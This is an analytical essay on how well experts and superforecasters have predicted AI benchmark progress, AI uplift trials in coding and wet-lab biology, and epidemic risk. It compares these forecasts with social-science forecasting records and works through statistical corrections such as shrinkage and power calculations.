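One in ten of the events that a good forecaster rates at 10% should happen, so a single unlikely outcome doesn't show that a forecast was wrong. Four unlikely outcomes out of four are stronger evidence of error. If these are the chances of doing at least as well as the models did, and if the four outcomes were unrelated, the chance of all four happening would be about 3 in 100,000 by the superforecasters' estimates and about 1 in 500 by the experts'. The outcomes were surely related, because faster progress in AI makes each of them more likely. But the chance of all four can't be higher than the chance of the least likely one, which is 2.3% for the superforecasters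 and 8.6% for the experts.

The same people expected too much from climate technology, so they were not simply pessimistic about technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes, compared with the two groups' respective forecasts of 0.32 million and 0.60 million.

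In all six of these comparisons, the superforecasters expected less change than the experts. This made them more accurate about hydrogen and carbon capture and less accurate about AI. Across the 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The tournament adds to the doubt about whether the superforecasters' low forecasts for the wet-lab trial showed skill, but it can't settle the question because different people were forecasting different things. It is still a reason not to expect superforecasters to do better than specialists on every question about AI.

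Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that continues the existing trend. The institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The group's median forecast was much more accurate than the typical individual's, but it did not beat the trend rule either.

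### The expert panel since 2025

The institute now runs a standing panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy who make new forecasts every month (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Superforecasters and members of the public also answer the questions. These tend to have earlier deadlines than those in the biorisk survey, so errors in either direction can show up sooner.

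In November and December 2025, the panel forecast the best score any model would reach on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. That was almost five years earlier than the median expert predicted, and it made the 2026 forecast at least 19 points too low.

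The result looks less dramatic when counted in problems. A reader commenting on the institute's post points out that the set had only 15 problems, so 33% means 5 of them, and a forecast of 14% means about 2. When the panel was answering, the best models had solved 1 problem each and 3 different problems between them. GPT-5.2 therefore added 2 to the number of problems that models had solved, which the commenter thinks is a smaller advance than one would assume from the scores.

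The objection is fair as a comment on the pace of progress, but it doesn't make the forecast right, because the panel was predicting the highest score on record. The rules do favour high outcomes, since the problems change over time and one good result on an easy set stands even if later models do worse on a harder one. A forecaster should allow for this by predicting a higher score than a typical model would get on a typical set. The median expert's forecast was evidently still too low. Others on the panel came closer, including the quarter of superforecasters who expected at least 60% by 2030.

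The panel's forecasts of METR's 80% time horizon are not yet clearly wrong. This horizon is the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports median forecasts for the longest horizon by the end of 2026 of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 hours from superforecasters and 3 hours from the public. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model with a horizon of 3.1 hours.

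That was already above the public's forecast and only about 10% below the experts', with more than seven months of the year left. Even if the horizon took a full year to double, it would reach almost 5 hours by the end of December, so the experts' forecast was probably too low. It would hold only if progress nearly stopped or if METR, for reasons unrelated to AI's abilities, did not measure a better model in time.

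The blog Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes a similar experience with the 50% horizon. Its author made predictions in mid-January, and by early March the one for METR's measure already looked too conservative. The author had also predicted that AI would not be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026. After a run of news about AI proving theorems, that prediction seemed to have failed too, but on a closer look the case was more ambiguous. This prediction is harder to judge than a horizon in hours, which can be read off a chart, because people can disagree about what the AI did and whether "able to get a paper into a top journal" requires anyone to actually submit the paper.

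People also disagree about what the forecasters predicted. In February 2026 the institute reported that the panel's median superforecaster expected AI to overtake superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting accuracy, by 2028. Good Judgment, which helped the institute recruit superforecasters for the 2022 tournament, objects in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that the full report "tells a very different story". Good Judgment has an interest in how people see superforecasters, but the dispute is worth settling before 2028, because otherwise each side will be scoring a different forecast.

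Some forecasts cannot be scored. Metaculus, a forecasting website, asked 143 people *What will be the highest scores in these AI benchmarks before September 2026?* It annulled the part about the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics.

### Forecasts that were close or too high

Forecasters did much better in a survey by AI Digest, a website that follows AI progress. In it, 421 people predicted the best scores that models would reach on five tests by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the median forecasts with the results. The starting scores below include o3's results, which came out while the survey was open.

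| Test | Starting score | Median forecast | Result | Forecast minus result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 = human experts) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | −0.03 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | +7 points |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | −20 points |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | −13 points |
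| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | −1 point |

Two forecasts were almost exact, two were too low, and one, for SWE-bench Verified, was too high. Forecasters expected models to gain 16 points on that test, but models gained only 9. On Cybench, where the forecast was too low, they expected 27 points and models gained 47. Relative to the actual gain, the 7-point error on SWE-bench Verified was larger than the error in either of the low forecasts. Some forecasters reasoned that scores usually climb quickly to the top of the scale once they pass the middle. The median forecast for SWE-bench Verified, 88%, was slightly above the 87% of problems that Epoch AI had seen at least one model solve.

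Company behavior may partly explain the Cybench error. Some respondents thought companies would avoid publishing a high score on hacking tasks because it would bring unwelcome attention. They were forecasting reported scores, so a low number was reasonable if they were right about that. Missing tests are a clearer problem for RE-Bench. Its final score came from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven problems, and Epoch thinks newer models from Anthropic or OpenAI might have scored higher if someone had tested them. Epoch first published the OSWorld result as 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%, which doubled the forecasters' error.

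These forecasters had advantages over those in the biorisk survey. They were forecasting only a year ahead and could see the current scores. Most had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. That expectation does not explain how well they did, because respondents who gave later dates did about as well. The short horizon and knowing the current scores probably mattered more, although the panel had both advantages for LiveCodeBench Pro and still forecast too low.

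The AI Digest forecasters also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high in 2025, which it did. Epoch reads this as a failure to foresee how much models could help non-experts, and compares it to a study, apparently the biorisk survey, in which experts were "drastically underestimating uplift". But the experts in that survey predicted that a model would reach a test score later than it did, while Parry and colleagues found that forecasters overestimated actual uplift in the wet-lab trial. OpenAI's rating is also a company's judgement about its own models rather than a measured effect on people, and a single event that forecasters rated at 30% is weak evidence that they were wrong.

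The clearest case of forecasting too much progress is *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress published in April 2025. It describes month by month how AI might come to automate its own development. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026), by Lifland and Kokotajlo, who also co-wrote the scenario, estimates that progress on the quantitative measures was roughly 65% as fast as in the scenario. At that rate, a level that the scenario reaches in 13 months would take 20.

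The 65% covers more than test scores. It also includes AI companies' revenue, which was higher than the scenario predicted, and the uplift that AI gives to AI researchers, which was much lower. Uplift got a low mark because the scenario started from too high an estimate. The AI Futures Project explains that the scenario came out before METR's coding trial and overestimated uplift in early 2025. The project now thinks that uplift in late 2025 was about as high as it had originally estimated for the start of the year.

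One of the graders adds in a comment on the blog Second Thoughts that they measured progress from the original, unrevised estimate. This choice can change the result a lot. In an invented example, the scenario has researchers working 1.3 times as fast with AI at the start of the year and 1.6 times as fast at the end, but the true figures are 1.1 and 1.3. Uplift rises by 0.2 instead of 0.3, two-thirds of the forecast pace. Measured from the scenario's starting point of 1.3, it does not rise at all. The overall grade therefore partly reflects an overestimate of how much AI helped in early 2025, the same mistake that the developers and experts made in the coding trial.

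## The record of forecasts in social science experiments

Economists and psychologists have collected forecasts of their experiments' results for years, mostly on subjects such as cash grants and reminders. Their record is far larger than the one for AI trials. It gives some idea of whether errors like those in the coding and wet-lab trials are normal, and how much a simple correction could have reduced them.

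### One hundred projects on the prediction platform

DellaVigna and Vivalt analysed all 100 projects that researchers posted on the Social Science Prediction Platform (SSPP) from 2020 to 2024. More than 4,700 people, by the platform's count, made 53,298 forecasts. Results exist for 66 of the projects. Before publishing their analysis, the two economists invited people to predict its findings in a survey called *Forecasting the SSPP Research Results* (2025). According to the survey's description, 34,000 of the forecasts have known results.

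On average, the forecasters overestimated the effects, but the average forecast for a study was still quite a good predictor of its result. If people always predicted twice the real effect, for example, halving their forecasts would give the correct figure.

Academics were more accurate than other people, but expertise in a study's field made no difference. The coding trial fits this pattern, since the economists and the machine-learning researchers gave almost identical forecasts. People who were more confident in their forecasts tended to be less accurate. In a post about the findings, Vivalt (2025) attributes this to overconfident individuals, which she and DellaVigna could tell because they could track the same people across surveys.

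Repeat forecasters as a group did not do better than other users either, but a paid panel that answered most of the surveys did. People who were accurate in one study tended to be accurate in others. DellaVigna and Vivalt call the consistently accurate ones "superforecasters", based on their results on the platform, not in forecasting tournaments. Consistency across studies is better evidence of skill than one wet-lab trial, although a habit of forecasting low would help here too.

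### Experts against simple rules

*Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (Bowen, 2022) compared predictions of experimental results by 640 behavioural scientists, taken from five studies, with simple rules such as "behavioral interventions have no effect". The scientists were consistently no better than the rules and often worse. They overestimated how well interventions work and how many published findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the studies.

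Bowen discusses an experiment on effort by DellaVigna and Pope, in which nearly 10,000 people did a simple online task under 18 treatments. The average of the 208 expert forecasts was informative about the results. But Bowen points out that economists overestimated the impact of several psychological phenomena, including time discounting (caring less about a reward because it comes later).

Forecasts can rank every treatment correctly and still be less accurate than always predicting zero, because a forecast of more than twice the true effect is further from the truth than zero is. A group's average forecast can also be accurate even when most of its members' forecasts are not.

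Bowen adds that the studies were probably unusually hard to predict, since most of them concerned ongoing or recent research. Scientists have less reason to run an experiment, or to ask for forecasts of its results, if everyone already knows what will happen. AI trials could be selected in the same way.

*Predicting Social Science Results* (Evans, Imai and Toussaert, 2025) covers 104 papers and more than 3,000 forecast outcomes. Results differed significantly from the average forecast more often than they differed significantly from zero. The forecasts were still of some use, because some ways of combining them beat random guessing at picking the better of two policies.

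Lack of information may not be the only cause of over-forecasting. In *Inaccurate forecasting of a randomized controlled trial*, Ahrenshop and colleagues gave some forecasters information suggesting that a trial might find no statistically significant effect. The forecasters were too optimistic about the trial, and those who called themselves experts were the most resistant to the information.

### The AI misses on a common scale

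Comparing errors across subjects requires a common unit, and Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, uses standard deviations. In her study, AI models read the published plans of economics studies and predicted results that came out after the models' training data ended. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most recent model in the comparison, missed by an average of 0.10 standard deviations across 21 papers, with a median miss of 0.05. Vivalt also calculated that forecasting each study in an older collection from the other studies of the same intervention and outcome would give an average miss of 0.17 standard deviations.

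For an outcome that people either achieve or don't, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share who achieve it. In the control arm of the wet-lab trial, p was 6.6%, so the standard deviation was about 25 percentage points. The full sample of forecasters missed the effect of AI by 16.4 points, or 0.66 standard deviations, and the superforecasters missed it by 0.38 standard deviations. In the hiring trial, the median recruiter missed the effect on job offers by only 0.04 standard deviations.

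For the coding trial, the forecast errors in standard deviations are approximate. The width of the trial's confidence interval implies that completion times had a standard deviation of roughly 0.6 on the log scale after METR adjusted for difficulty. Dividing the forecast errors by that figure gives about 0.7 standard deviations for the developers and 1.1 for the economists. The unadjusted times must have varied more, so dividing by their standard deviation would give smaller errors, but even half the developers' error would be twice the average in the older collection.

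These comparisons are between human forecasts and AI models and past studies, so they don't show how the coding and wet-lab forecasters would rank among people. But they suggest that these forecasters' errors were large by the standards of social science, partly because they predicted large effects. Vivalt reports that always predicting zero would have given an average squared error of 0.040 for the same 21 papers. The square root of that is 0.2, so the effects were typically around 0.2 standard deviations, while the wet-lab forecasters predicted a gain of about 0.6.

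Part of every forecast error comes from noise in the trial result. Vivalt corrects for this by subtracting the squared standard error of each result from the squared forecast error. For the developers in the coding trial, the correction removes about 3% of the squared forecast error. For the wet-lab forecasters, it removes about 7% if the effect is measured in percentage points, but about a third if it is measured as the logarithm of the risk ratio, because a ratio estimated from only nine successes is very imprecise.

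### Why forecasts tend to be too high

Forecasters learn what to expect partly from published studies, which report inflated effects. Suppose a treatment raises a score by 10 points, and many teams test it in small trials, each with a standard error of 10 points. Only about 17% of the trials will find a statistically significant benefit, and those will report an average gain of about 25 points. If journals publish only the significant results, someone who carefully reads every published study will forecast about two and a half times the true effect.

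*Only about half of social science findings held up when retested* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a large replication project covering economics, education, business, sociology and political science. Success rates were similar across fields. Someone who takes published effects at face value will expect too much on average, although a failed replication doesn't prove that an effect is zero.

Early studies can also mislead because, as *How Do Policymakers Update* points out, pilot programmes run by charities often show larger but less certain effects, and often do worse when expanded. A reader who ignores the uncertainty will therefore overestimate the effects. Vivalt reports that people do roughly this, changing their minds too much after an imprecise finding and too little after a precise one.

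Forecasters also seem to give too little weight to the possibility that a treatment will have no effect. Someone may think that a treatment has an even chance of working and would raise a score by 20 points if it did. The average effect is then 10 points, but they may answer 20 because they picture the treatment working. Bowen connects over-forecasting with what the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called "What you see is all there is", the habit of judging from whatever comes to mind and neglecting what doesn't.

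The same error can arise within a trial, when a treatment helps some people and not others. Gelman and colleagues, in *Hypothesizing an effect size by considering individual variation*, recommend thinking about the distribution of effects before guessing the average. If tasks are equally long, and AI cuts the time needed by 40% on a third of them and doesn't change it on the rest, the average saving is about 13%. A developer who remembers the tasks where AI was most useful will forecast a saving closer to 40%.

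Not every effect is smaller than forecast. Evans and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers handed in "lost" wallets and counted how many were returned.

| | No money | $13 | $94 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 69% | 69% | 66% |
| Observed | 39% | 57% | 66% |

The economists expected that putting $94 in a wallet would lower the return rate by 3 percentage points, but it raised the rate by 27. They predicted the return rate for the fullest wallets exactly but greatly overestimated it for the empty ones.

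### Shrinkage, step by step

If forecasts are informative but too high, researchers can use past errors to correct new forecasts. They first collect earlier studies that have both a forecast and a result, preferably in the same unit. Here are four invented examples.

| Study | Forecast effect | Observed effect | Corrected forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| 2 | 20 | 16 | 11 |
| 3 | 30 | 12 | 16 |
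| 4 | 40 | 22 | 21 |

They then fit a straight line through the pairs, with the observed effect as the quantity to predict:

observed effect = a + b × forecast + error

The slope, b, is how much the observed effect rises on average when the forecast rises by 1. The intercept, a, is the effect to expect when the forecast is zero. Forecasts that need no correction have a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0. For these four studies, the line that minimises the squared errors has a slope of 0.5 and an intercept of 1. A new forecast of 24 therefore becomes 1 + 0.5 × 24, or 13.

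The correction removes most of the error in studies 1, 3 and 4 but slightly increases the error in study 2, from 4 to 5. It also looks more accurate here than it is, because the line was fitted to the same four results. Researchers have to test it on studies not used to fit it.

A slope below 1 doesn't always mean that forecasters are too optimistic. It can also come from random error. Suppose their forecasts are right on average, but each one equals the true effect plus some noise. The slope is then

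b = variance of true effects ÷ (variance of true effects + variance of the noise)

If the true effects and the noise in forecasts both have a variance of 100, the slope of true effects on forecasts is 0.5. An extreme forecast is then partly due to noise, so it should be adjusted toward the average effect, which need not be zero. Averaging four forecasters with independent errors cuts the noise variance to 25 and raises the slope to 0.8. A correction learned from individuals would therefore move a group's average forecast too far toward the average effect.

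Shrinkage in the narrower sense drops the intercept and multiplies the forecast by b. DellaVigna and Vivalt shrink the forecasts and also give more weight to forecasters with a record of accuracy.

### Correcting the coding and wet-lab forecasts

The table below shows the forecasts multiplied by each of three factors. The first, 0.86, is the slope that Vivalt reports for GPT-6 Astra's forecasts of economics experiments. It describes an AI model, so for human forecasters it is only an example of a mild correction. The second, 0.5, is an assumed example of a strong correction. The third, zero, is the most extreme shrinkage possible. The percentages in brackets are the share of the original miss that each correction removes. The coding rows and the risk ratio use the log scale.

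| Forecast | Original | Observed | × 0.86 | × 0.5 | × 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, developers | −24% time | +19% | −21% (9%) | −13% (31%) | 0% (61%) |
| Coding, economists | −39% time | +19% | −35% (10%) | −22% (37%) | 0% (74%) |
| Wet lab, difference | +15 points | −1.4 points | +12.9 (13%) | +7.5 (46%) | 0 (91%) |
| Wet lab, risk ratio | 2.25 | 0.79 | 2.0 (11%) | 1.5 (39%) | 1.0 (77%) |

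The mild correction makes little difference. Halving the forecasts removes between 31% and 46% of the misses, and in the wet-lab trial it gives a risk ratio of 1.5, close to the pooled estimate of 1.42 for a typical task. But halving corrects only the forecast of AI's effect. The forecasters also expected 12% of novices to succeed without AI, so a ratio of 1.5 would still imply that 18% succeed with it, more than three times the observed rate.

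Developers in the coding trial forecast a speedup, but AI slowed them down by 19%. Multiplying their forecast by a factor between 0 and 1 could not have corrected it, because even a factor of zero would give a forecast of no effect, not a slowdown.

An intercept could turn the developers' forecast of a speedup into a slowdown. With a slope of 0.5, this would happen only if past studies showed that treatments forecast to have no effect typically made work take at least 15% longer. To match the observed 19% slowdown, those treatments would have to have made work take about 36% longer. Ordinary social science experiments are unlikely to show such an intercept. In Vivalt's recent sample, relatively few results were negative after she reversed signs where necessary so that positive always meant good.

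### Choosing a sample size

Corrected forecasts are most useful before a trial begins. The number of participants a trial needs is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the effect. The trial needs about 1.35 times as many people if the corrected effect is 0.86 times the original forecast, and about four times as many if it is half the forecast.

Active Site planned the wet-lab trial on the assumption that AI would raise success from 18.8% to 40.4%. With about 75 people in each arm, the trial would have a 90% chance of detecting that gain. If the assumed gain were halved, success with AI would be 29.6%. By a standard formula for a one-sided test for a benefit, 75 people per arm would then give about a 46% chance of detecting the gain, and a 90% chance would require about 265 per arm. Even if Active Site could not have run a trial that large, the calculation would have shown that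 the planned trial could easily miss a real but moderate benefit.

A corrected forecast is still uncertain, and planners who treat it as exact will overestimate their trial's chance of a statistically significant result. Suppose they think gains of 0, 10.8 and 21.6 points are equally likely. With 265 people in each arm, the chance of a significant result is about 5% if there is no gain (a false positive), 90% if the gain is 10.8 points, and nearly 100% if it is 21.6 points. These chances average 65%, but a power calculation based on the average gain gives 90%.

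The correction also can't fix a bad forecast of how the control arm will perform, which was a large source of forecasting error in the wet-lab trial. For that, researchers would need a separate record of how well people forecast unaided performance.

### Whether the correction carries over to AI

A factor learned from social science is useful for AI trials only if forecasters make similar errors in both. The platform's projects include cash grants, teacher training and changes to online shops. A cash grant stays much the same between the forecast and the trial, but AI tools change quickly, so a forecaster has to judge the tool as well as its effect on people. Forecasts might be too high because forecasters expect too much of AI in general, or because they picture a better model than the one in the trial.

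The two coding trials give a rough idea of how unstable a correction factor could be. Multiplying the developers' original forecast by −0.63 on the log scale gives the result of the first trial. Multiplying it by 0.72 gives the 18% saving that METR estimated for the returning developers later in 2025. METR considers the second estimate unreliable, so these numbers are only illustrative. But if AI's effect did change that much within a year, a factor learned from the first trial would have been badly wrong for the second.

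Shrinking forecasts can also make them less accurate when forecasters expect too little. In AI Digest's survey, the median forecaster expected scores on the hacking test Cybench to rise by 27 points in 2025, but they rose by 47. Halving the forecast gain would have increased the error from 20 points to almost 34. In the hiring trial, the median recruiter predicted no difference in job offers, so multiplying that forecast by any factor would leave it unchanged.

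A correction specific to AI trials would avoid some of these problems, but only the coding, wet-lab and hiring trials seem to have published both forecasts and results. Fitting a slope and an intercept to three studies would leave almost no information for judging the fit. The three also differ in who made the forecasts and what the forecasts were about.

More detailed questions might reduce forecast errors before any correction is applied. Vivalt finds that AI models forecast more accurately when study plans are longer, although this is only a correlation. For an AI trial, the most useful details would probably be which models participants will have and what happens if a better one comes out during the trial, as GPT-5 did two weeks before the wet-lab trial ended.

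## How forecasters revised their risk estimates

The people who forecast the wet-lab trial also estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic, before and after they learned the trial's result. In its earlier biorisk survey, the Forecasting Research Institute had asked other experts how that risk would change if AI gained certain abilities. One was matching top virologists on the VCT, which a model had already done by the time the wet-lab survey began.

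### Conditional forecasts in the biorisk survey

Respondents to the biorisk survey estimated the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then estimated it again for each of thirteen scenarios in which AI had achieved a particular result in the first quarter of 2026. The median expert put the risk at 0.3% before considering any scenario, and at 1.5% if a model matched the best of five virology teams. The generalist forecasters gave similar answers, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

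In another scenario, AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus, and the median expert put the risk at 1.25%. The median estimate fell back to 0.4% when the experts also assumed that AI companies would protect their models against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety rules) and that the law would require companies that sell synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders.

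A respondent can consistently combine a low overall risk with a much higher conditional one, but only by thinking the condition unlikely. If p is the chance that a model meets the condition in time, then

overall risk = p × risk if met + (1 − p) × risk if not met

The overall risk is 0.3%, and the risk if a model meets the condition is 1.5%. The probability p that a model meets the condition can therefore be at most 20%, because 20% of 1.5% is 0.3%. If the risk is 0.2% when no model meets the condition, p is about 8%. This is only a rough check, since the two medians may come from different forecasters, but it agrees with the median forecast that models would not match the virologists until after 2030.

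A conditional forecast reflects what the condition suggests about the world as well as what it would cause. An expert who learns that a model has matched top virologists years earlier than expected may conclude that AI is advancing faster in general, including in areas unrelated to virology. This might explain why the experts estimated a higher risk if AI reached a certain score on a written test (1.5%) than if half of non-experts could make influenza (1.25%). The gap may also be noise, since few people can reliably tell a risk of 1.25% from one of 1.5%.

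### What changed after the wet-lab result

In the wet-lab survey, Parry and colleagues asked how likely it was that an outbreak in 2028 would cause at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Before the result, the median for all 77 forecasters was 0.3%. A quarter of them gave 0.005% or less, and another quarter gave 1% or more, at least 200 times as much.

Three months later, 65 of the 77 learned the trial's result and answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

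The downward shift is unlikely to be chance. If people who changed their minds were equally likely to go up or down, a split at least as uneven as 26 to 9 would occur less than 1% of the time. The size of the shift is much less certain. Parry and colleagues give a median of 0.3% in their text but 0.2% in one chart, and explain that the chart covers all 77 original respondents while the 0.3% covers the 65 who answered twice. (Elsewhere they give 0.3% for all 77.) If leaving out twelve people can move the median by 0.1 percentage points, a fall of that size after the trial is weak evidence of how far opinion moved.

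It is unclear how much of the shift came from the trial, because the survey had no control arm of forecasters who answered twice without learning the result. The forecasters also saw each other's estimates, and their estimates became more alike. The 15 most accurate forecasters had less reason to be surprised by the result, but 6 of them (40%, the same share as in the whole group) lowered their risk estimates, 8 made no change and 1 raised theirs. Their median estimate fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

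Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters to imagine a repeat of the trial in 2026 with newer models. If 5% of the novices with models succeeded, the median risk estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 0.7% if 25% succeeded with models and 5% without, and to 1.3% if half succeeded. Each extra percentage point of success added about 0.02 percentage points of risk. A straight line through the three estimates gives about 0.2% at zero success, which would be the risk from everything other than novices with AI.

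### Why the estimate started at 0.3% again

OpenAI's o3 had met the VCT condition by April 2025, with a score of 44%. By May 2026, the latest models scored 55% to 61% on the test, according to the Hindustan Times. The wet-lab survey began months after o3's result, so the condition already held when its forecasters answered. If they had shared the median expert's view in the biorisk survey, their estimates would have started at about 1.5%, but at least three-quarters of them gave 1% or less.

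This looks as if forecasters called a development dangerous and then ignored it when it happened. But the two surveys differ in several ways.

| | Biorisk survey | Wet-lab survey |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 46 experts, 22 generalists | 47 experts, 30 superforecasters |
| Event in 2028 | Human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths | Human-caused outbreak with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage |
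| Median risk, no condition | 0.3% (experts) | 0.3% (everyone) |
| Median risk if half of novices succeed in the laboratory | 1.25% (making influenza virus) | 1.3% (the trial's three core tasks) |

The different mix of respondents probably explains little, because the experts and generalists in the biorisk survey gave similar answers. It matters more that the two panels were made up of different people, so the medians could match even if everyone had updated their estimates. The difference in how the surveys defined the event makes the match slightly harder to explain. The wet-lab survey also counted outbreaks that kill fewer people but do great economic damage, and the same person should give that broader event a risk at least as high.

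The wording of the questions seems more important. Experts in the biorisk survey had to imagine a specific achievement that most of them thought was years away, then estimate how dangerous the world would be if it happened. Forecasters in the wet-lab survey gave an overall estimate, and some may not have known about o3's result or considered it. Those who did know could also see that the model had been released without an obvious disaster. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all strengthened their precautions during 2025, according to the Hindustan Times, and the biorisk experts had thought that safeguards could remove most of the added risk.

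The two panels agree much more closely about laboratory ability. Both put the risk at about 1.3% if half of novices could do the work, even though Active Site describes the virus in its trial as generally simpler to build than influenza. So they seem to disagree mainly about what a high VCT score means. The biorisk experts' 1.5% may have been too high from the start because they assumed that a model with that score would be more useful in a laboratory than it was. Or the wet-lab forecasters may have given the score too little weight. The institute could find out more by asking the biorisk experts for a new estimate now that a model has met their condition.

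Waiting until 2028 will hardly show whether 0.3% or 1.5% was the more accurate estimate, because a year without an epidemic is almost equally likely under both. A forecaster who put the risk at 0.3% gave a 99.7% chance of no epidemic, and one who put it at 1.5% gave a 98.5% chance.

### Whether the revision was too small

The forecasters had expected 27% of novices with AI to succeed, but only 5.2% did. The trial concerns only one source of the risk, which may justify cutting the risk estimate only from 0.3% to 0.2% after a fivefold error. Parry and colleagues also count accidental releases, such as a leak from a professional laboratory, as human-caused, and the trial provides no evidence about those.

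A forecaster might attribute 40% of the 0.3% risk to novices with AI and assume that this part is proportional to their success rate. Dividing this part by five lowers the total to about 0.2%, which matches the actual revision. If novices account for only 10% of the risk, the total falls to 0.28%, and a forecaster who rounds would report no change. The 30 people who kept their estimates may therefore have taken the result seriously.

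Most of the forecasters thought that success in the trial was strongly correlated with being able to make an influenza virus over several months. After the result, the forecasters accepted that they had been wrong about novices in the laboratory. They lowered their forecasts of how many novices could complete such a project much more than their forecasts of an outbreak.

A risk model published before the trial also helps to explain why the link is loose. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates the yearly chance that an individual or very small group deliberately starts an epidemic. It multiplies five quantities: the number of people at different levels of training, the share who could make a virus, the share who would escape being stopped, the share who would try, and how often an attack would spread into an epidemic. A sixth quantity, the number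 of deaths, converts the probability into expected harm. The trial is evidence about one of the six, the share who could make a virus.

Righetti estimates a risk of 0.15% a year without further help from AI. His estimate rises to 1.0% if a trial finds that AI enables another 10% of science and engineering graduates to make influenza, and if AI also helps to produce workable attack plans. The median estimates from eleven reviewers were lower, at 0.1% and 0.6%. These estimates are very uncertain, and Righetti's 90% range for his 1.0% estimate runs from 0.15% to 13%.

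The upper end of the wet-lab trial's interval for the effect of AI was 6.9 points, below Righetti's threshold of 10, and the trial used an easier virus. So the first half of his condition probably did not hold in mid-2025. In his model, this leaves the risk at its baseline of 0.15% but doesn't reduce it below that. A forecaster who had never expected AI to help much would have had no reason to lower their estimate.

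Another reason for a small revision is that the forecasters were estimating risk in 2028, while the trial tested models from 2025. Righetti says in his METR post that four leading models came out while the trial was running. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that leading models could do, partly because better tools and more skilled users could raise the effect. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which could make real projects harder than the tasks.

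Some think that even a small reduction in risk estimates was too much. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so specialists rely too heavily on people's inexperience as protection. The trial partly supports them, since 55% of novices learned to grow cells without AI, but only 12% went on to produce the virus. Righetti also points out that the trial did not test whether AI helps teams of trained experts design new weapons. Anyone who sees that as the main danger had little reason to raise or lower their estimates.

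The best argument that forecasters revised too little comes from their answers to hypothetical questions. When the hypothetical success rate dropped from 25% to 5%, their estimate of the risk fell by more than half, from 0.7% to 0.3%. The actual results fell short by about as much, but the median estimate fell by only a third. Part of this difference is reasonable, because a poor result in 2026 would be better evidence about 2028 than a poor result in 2025. The rest may not mean much, because the medians are so unstable.

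### Forecasts for a repeat of the trial

The forecasters also predicted what would happen if Active Site ran the trial again. After seeing the 2025 result, they gave a median forecast that 7% of novices with models would succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030. The 2030 figure is less than half the 27% they had expected for 2025 before seeing the result.

This revision is much larger than the one to the risk estimate, and it may be an overreaction. The observed 5.2% is compatible with a true rate of 13%, yet the middle half of the forecasts for 2026 ran only from 6% to 7.5%, a difference of about one successful novice in a group of that size. That range is far narrower than the uncertainty about what a repeat of the trial would find. It shows how closely the forecasters agreed, and they agreed partly because they had all seen the same result and each other's answers.

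A trial of the same size would also be a poor test of these forecasts. If the true success rate with models were 7%, chance alone could easily produce anywhere from 1 to 10 successes (1% to 13%). The result could not show whether 7% or 11% was the better forecast for 2026, though 20 or 30 successes could show that both were far too low.

Active Site says it is committed to repeating the trial, but nobody seems to have reported a repeat by December 2026. Rodriguez and colleagues found in their reanalysis that newer models made fewer of the old mistakes, which suggests that 7% may be too low. But they tested no new novices, so the reanalysis can't show how many people would succeed in the lab.

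### The case for registering forecasts

Righetti argues in his METR post that researchers should register predictions before a trial to give readers a reference point for the result. In this case, he could say that the result surprised most experts and superforecasters and led several of them to lower their risk estimates somewhat. He thinks this makes the trial more useful to people making decisions.

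He also values the trial because it measured how well novices do without AI, which specialists had disagreed about. He gives the example of a future gain of 15 percentage points, which would now be easier to interpret. Given the control arm's 6.6% success rate, a repeat trial of the same size would have roughly a three-in-four chance of detecting a gain that large.

Conditional forecasts, which state beforehand what each possible result would imply for the risk, make it harder for people who dislike a result to reinterpret it afterwards. Active Site wanted the survey partly for this reason. Righetti also urges AI companies to decide in advance which results would lead them to switch on stronger safeguards, and to build those safeguards early. A company that starts building them only after a worrying result may need months. For instance, a company could commit to acting if a trial finds a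 gain of 15 points, whatever its staff think of the risk estimates.

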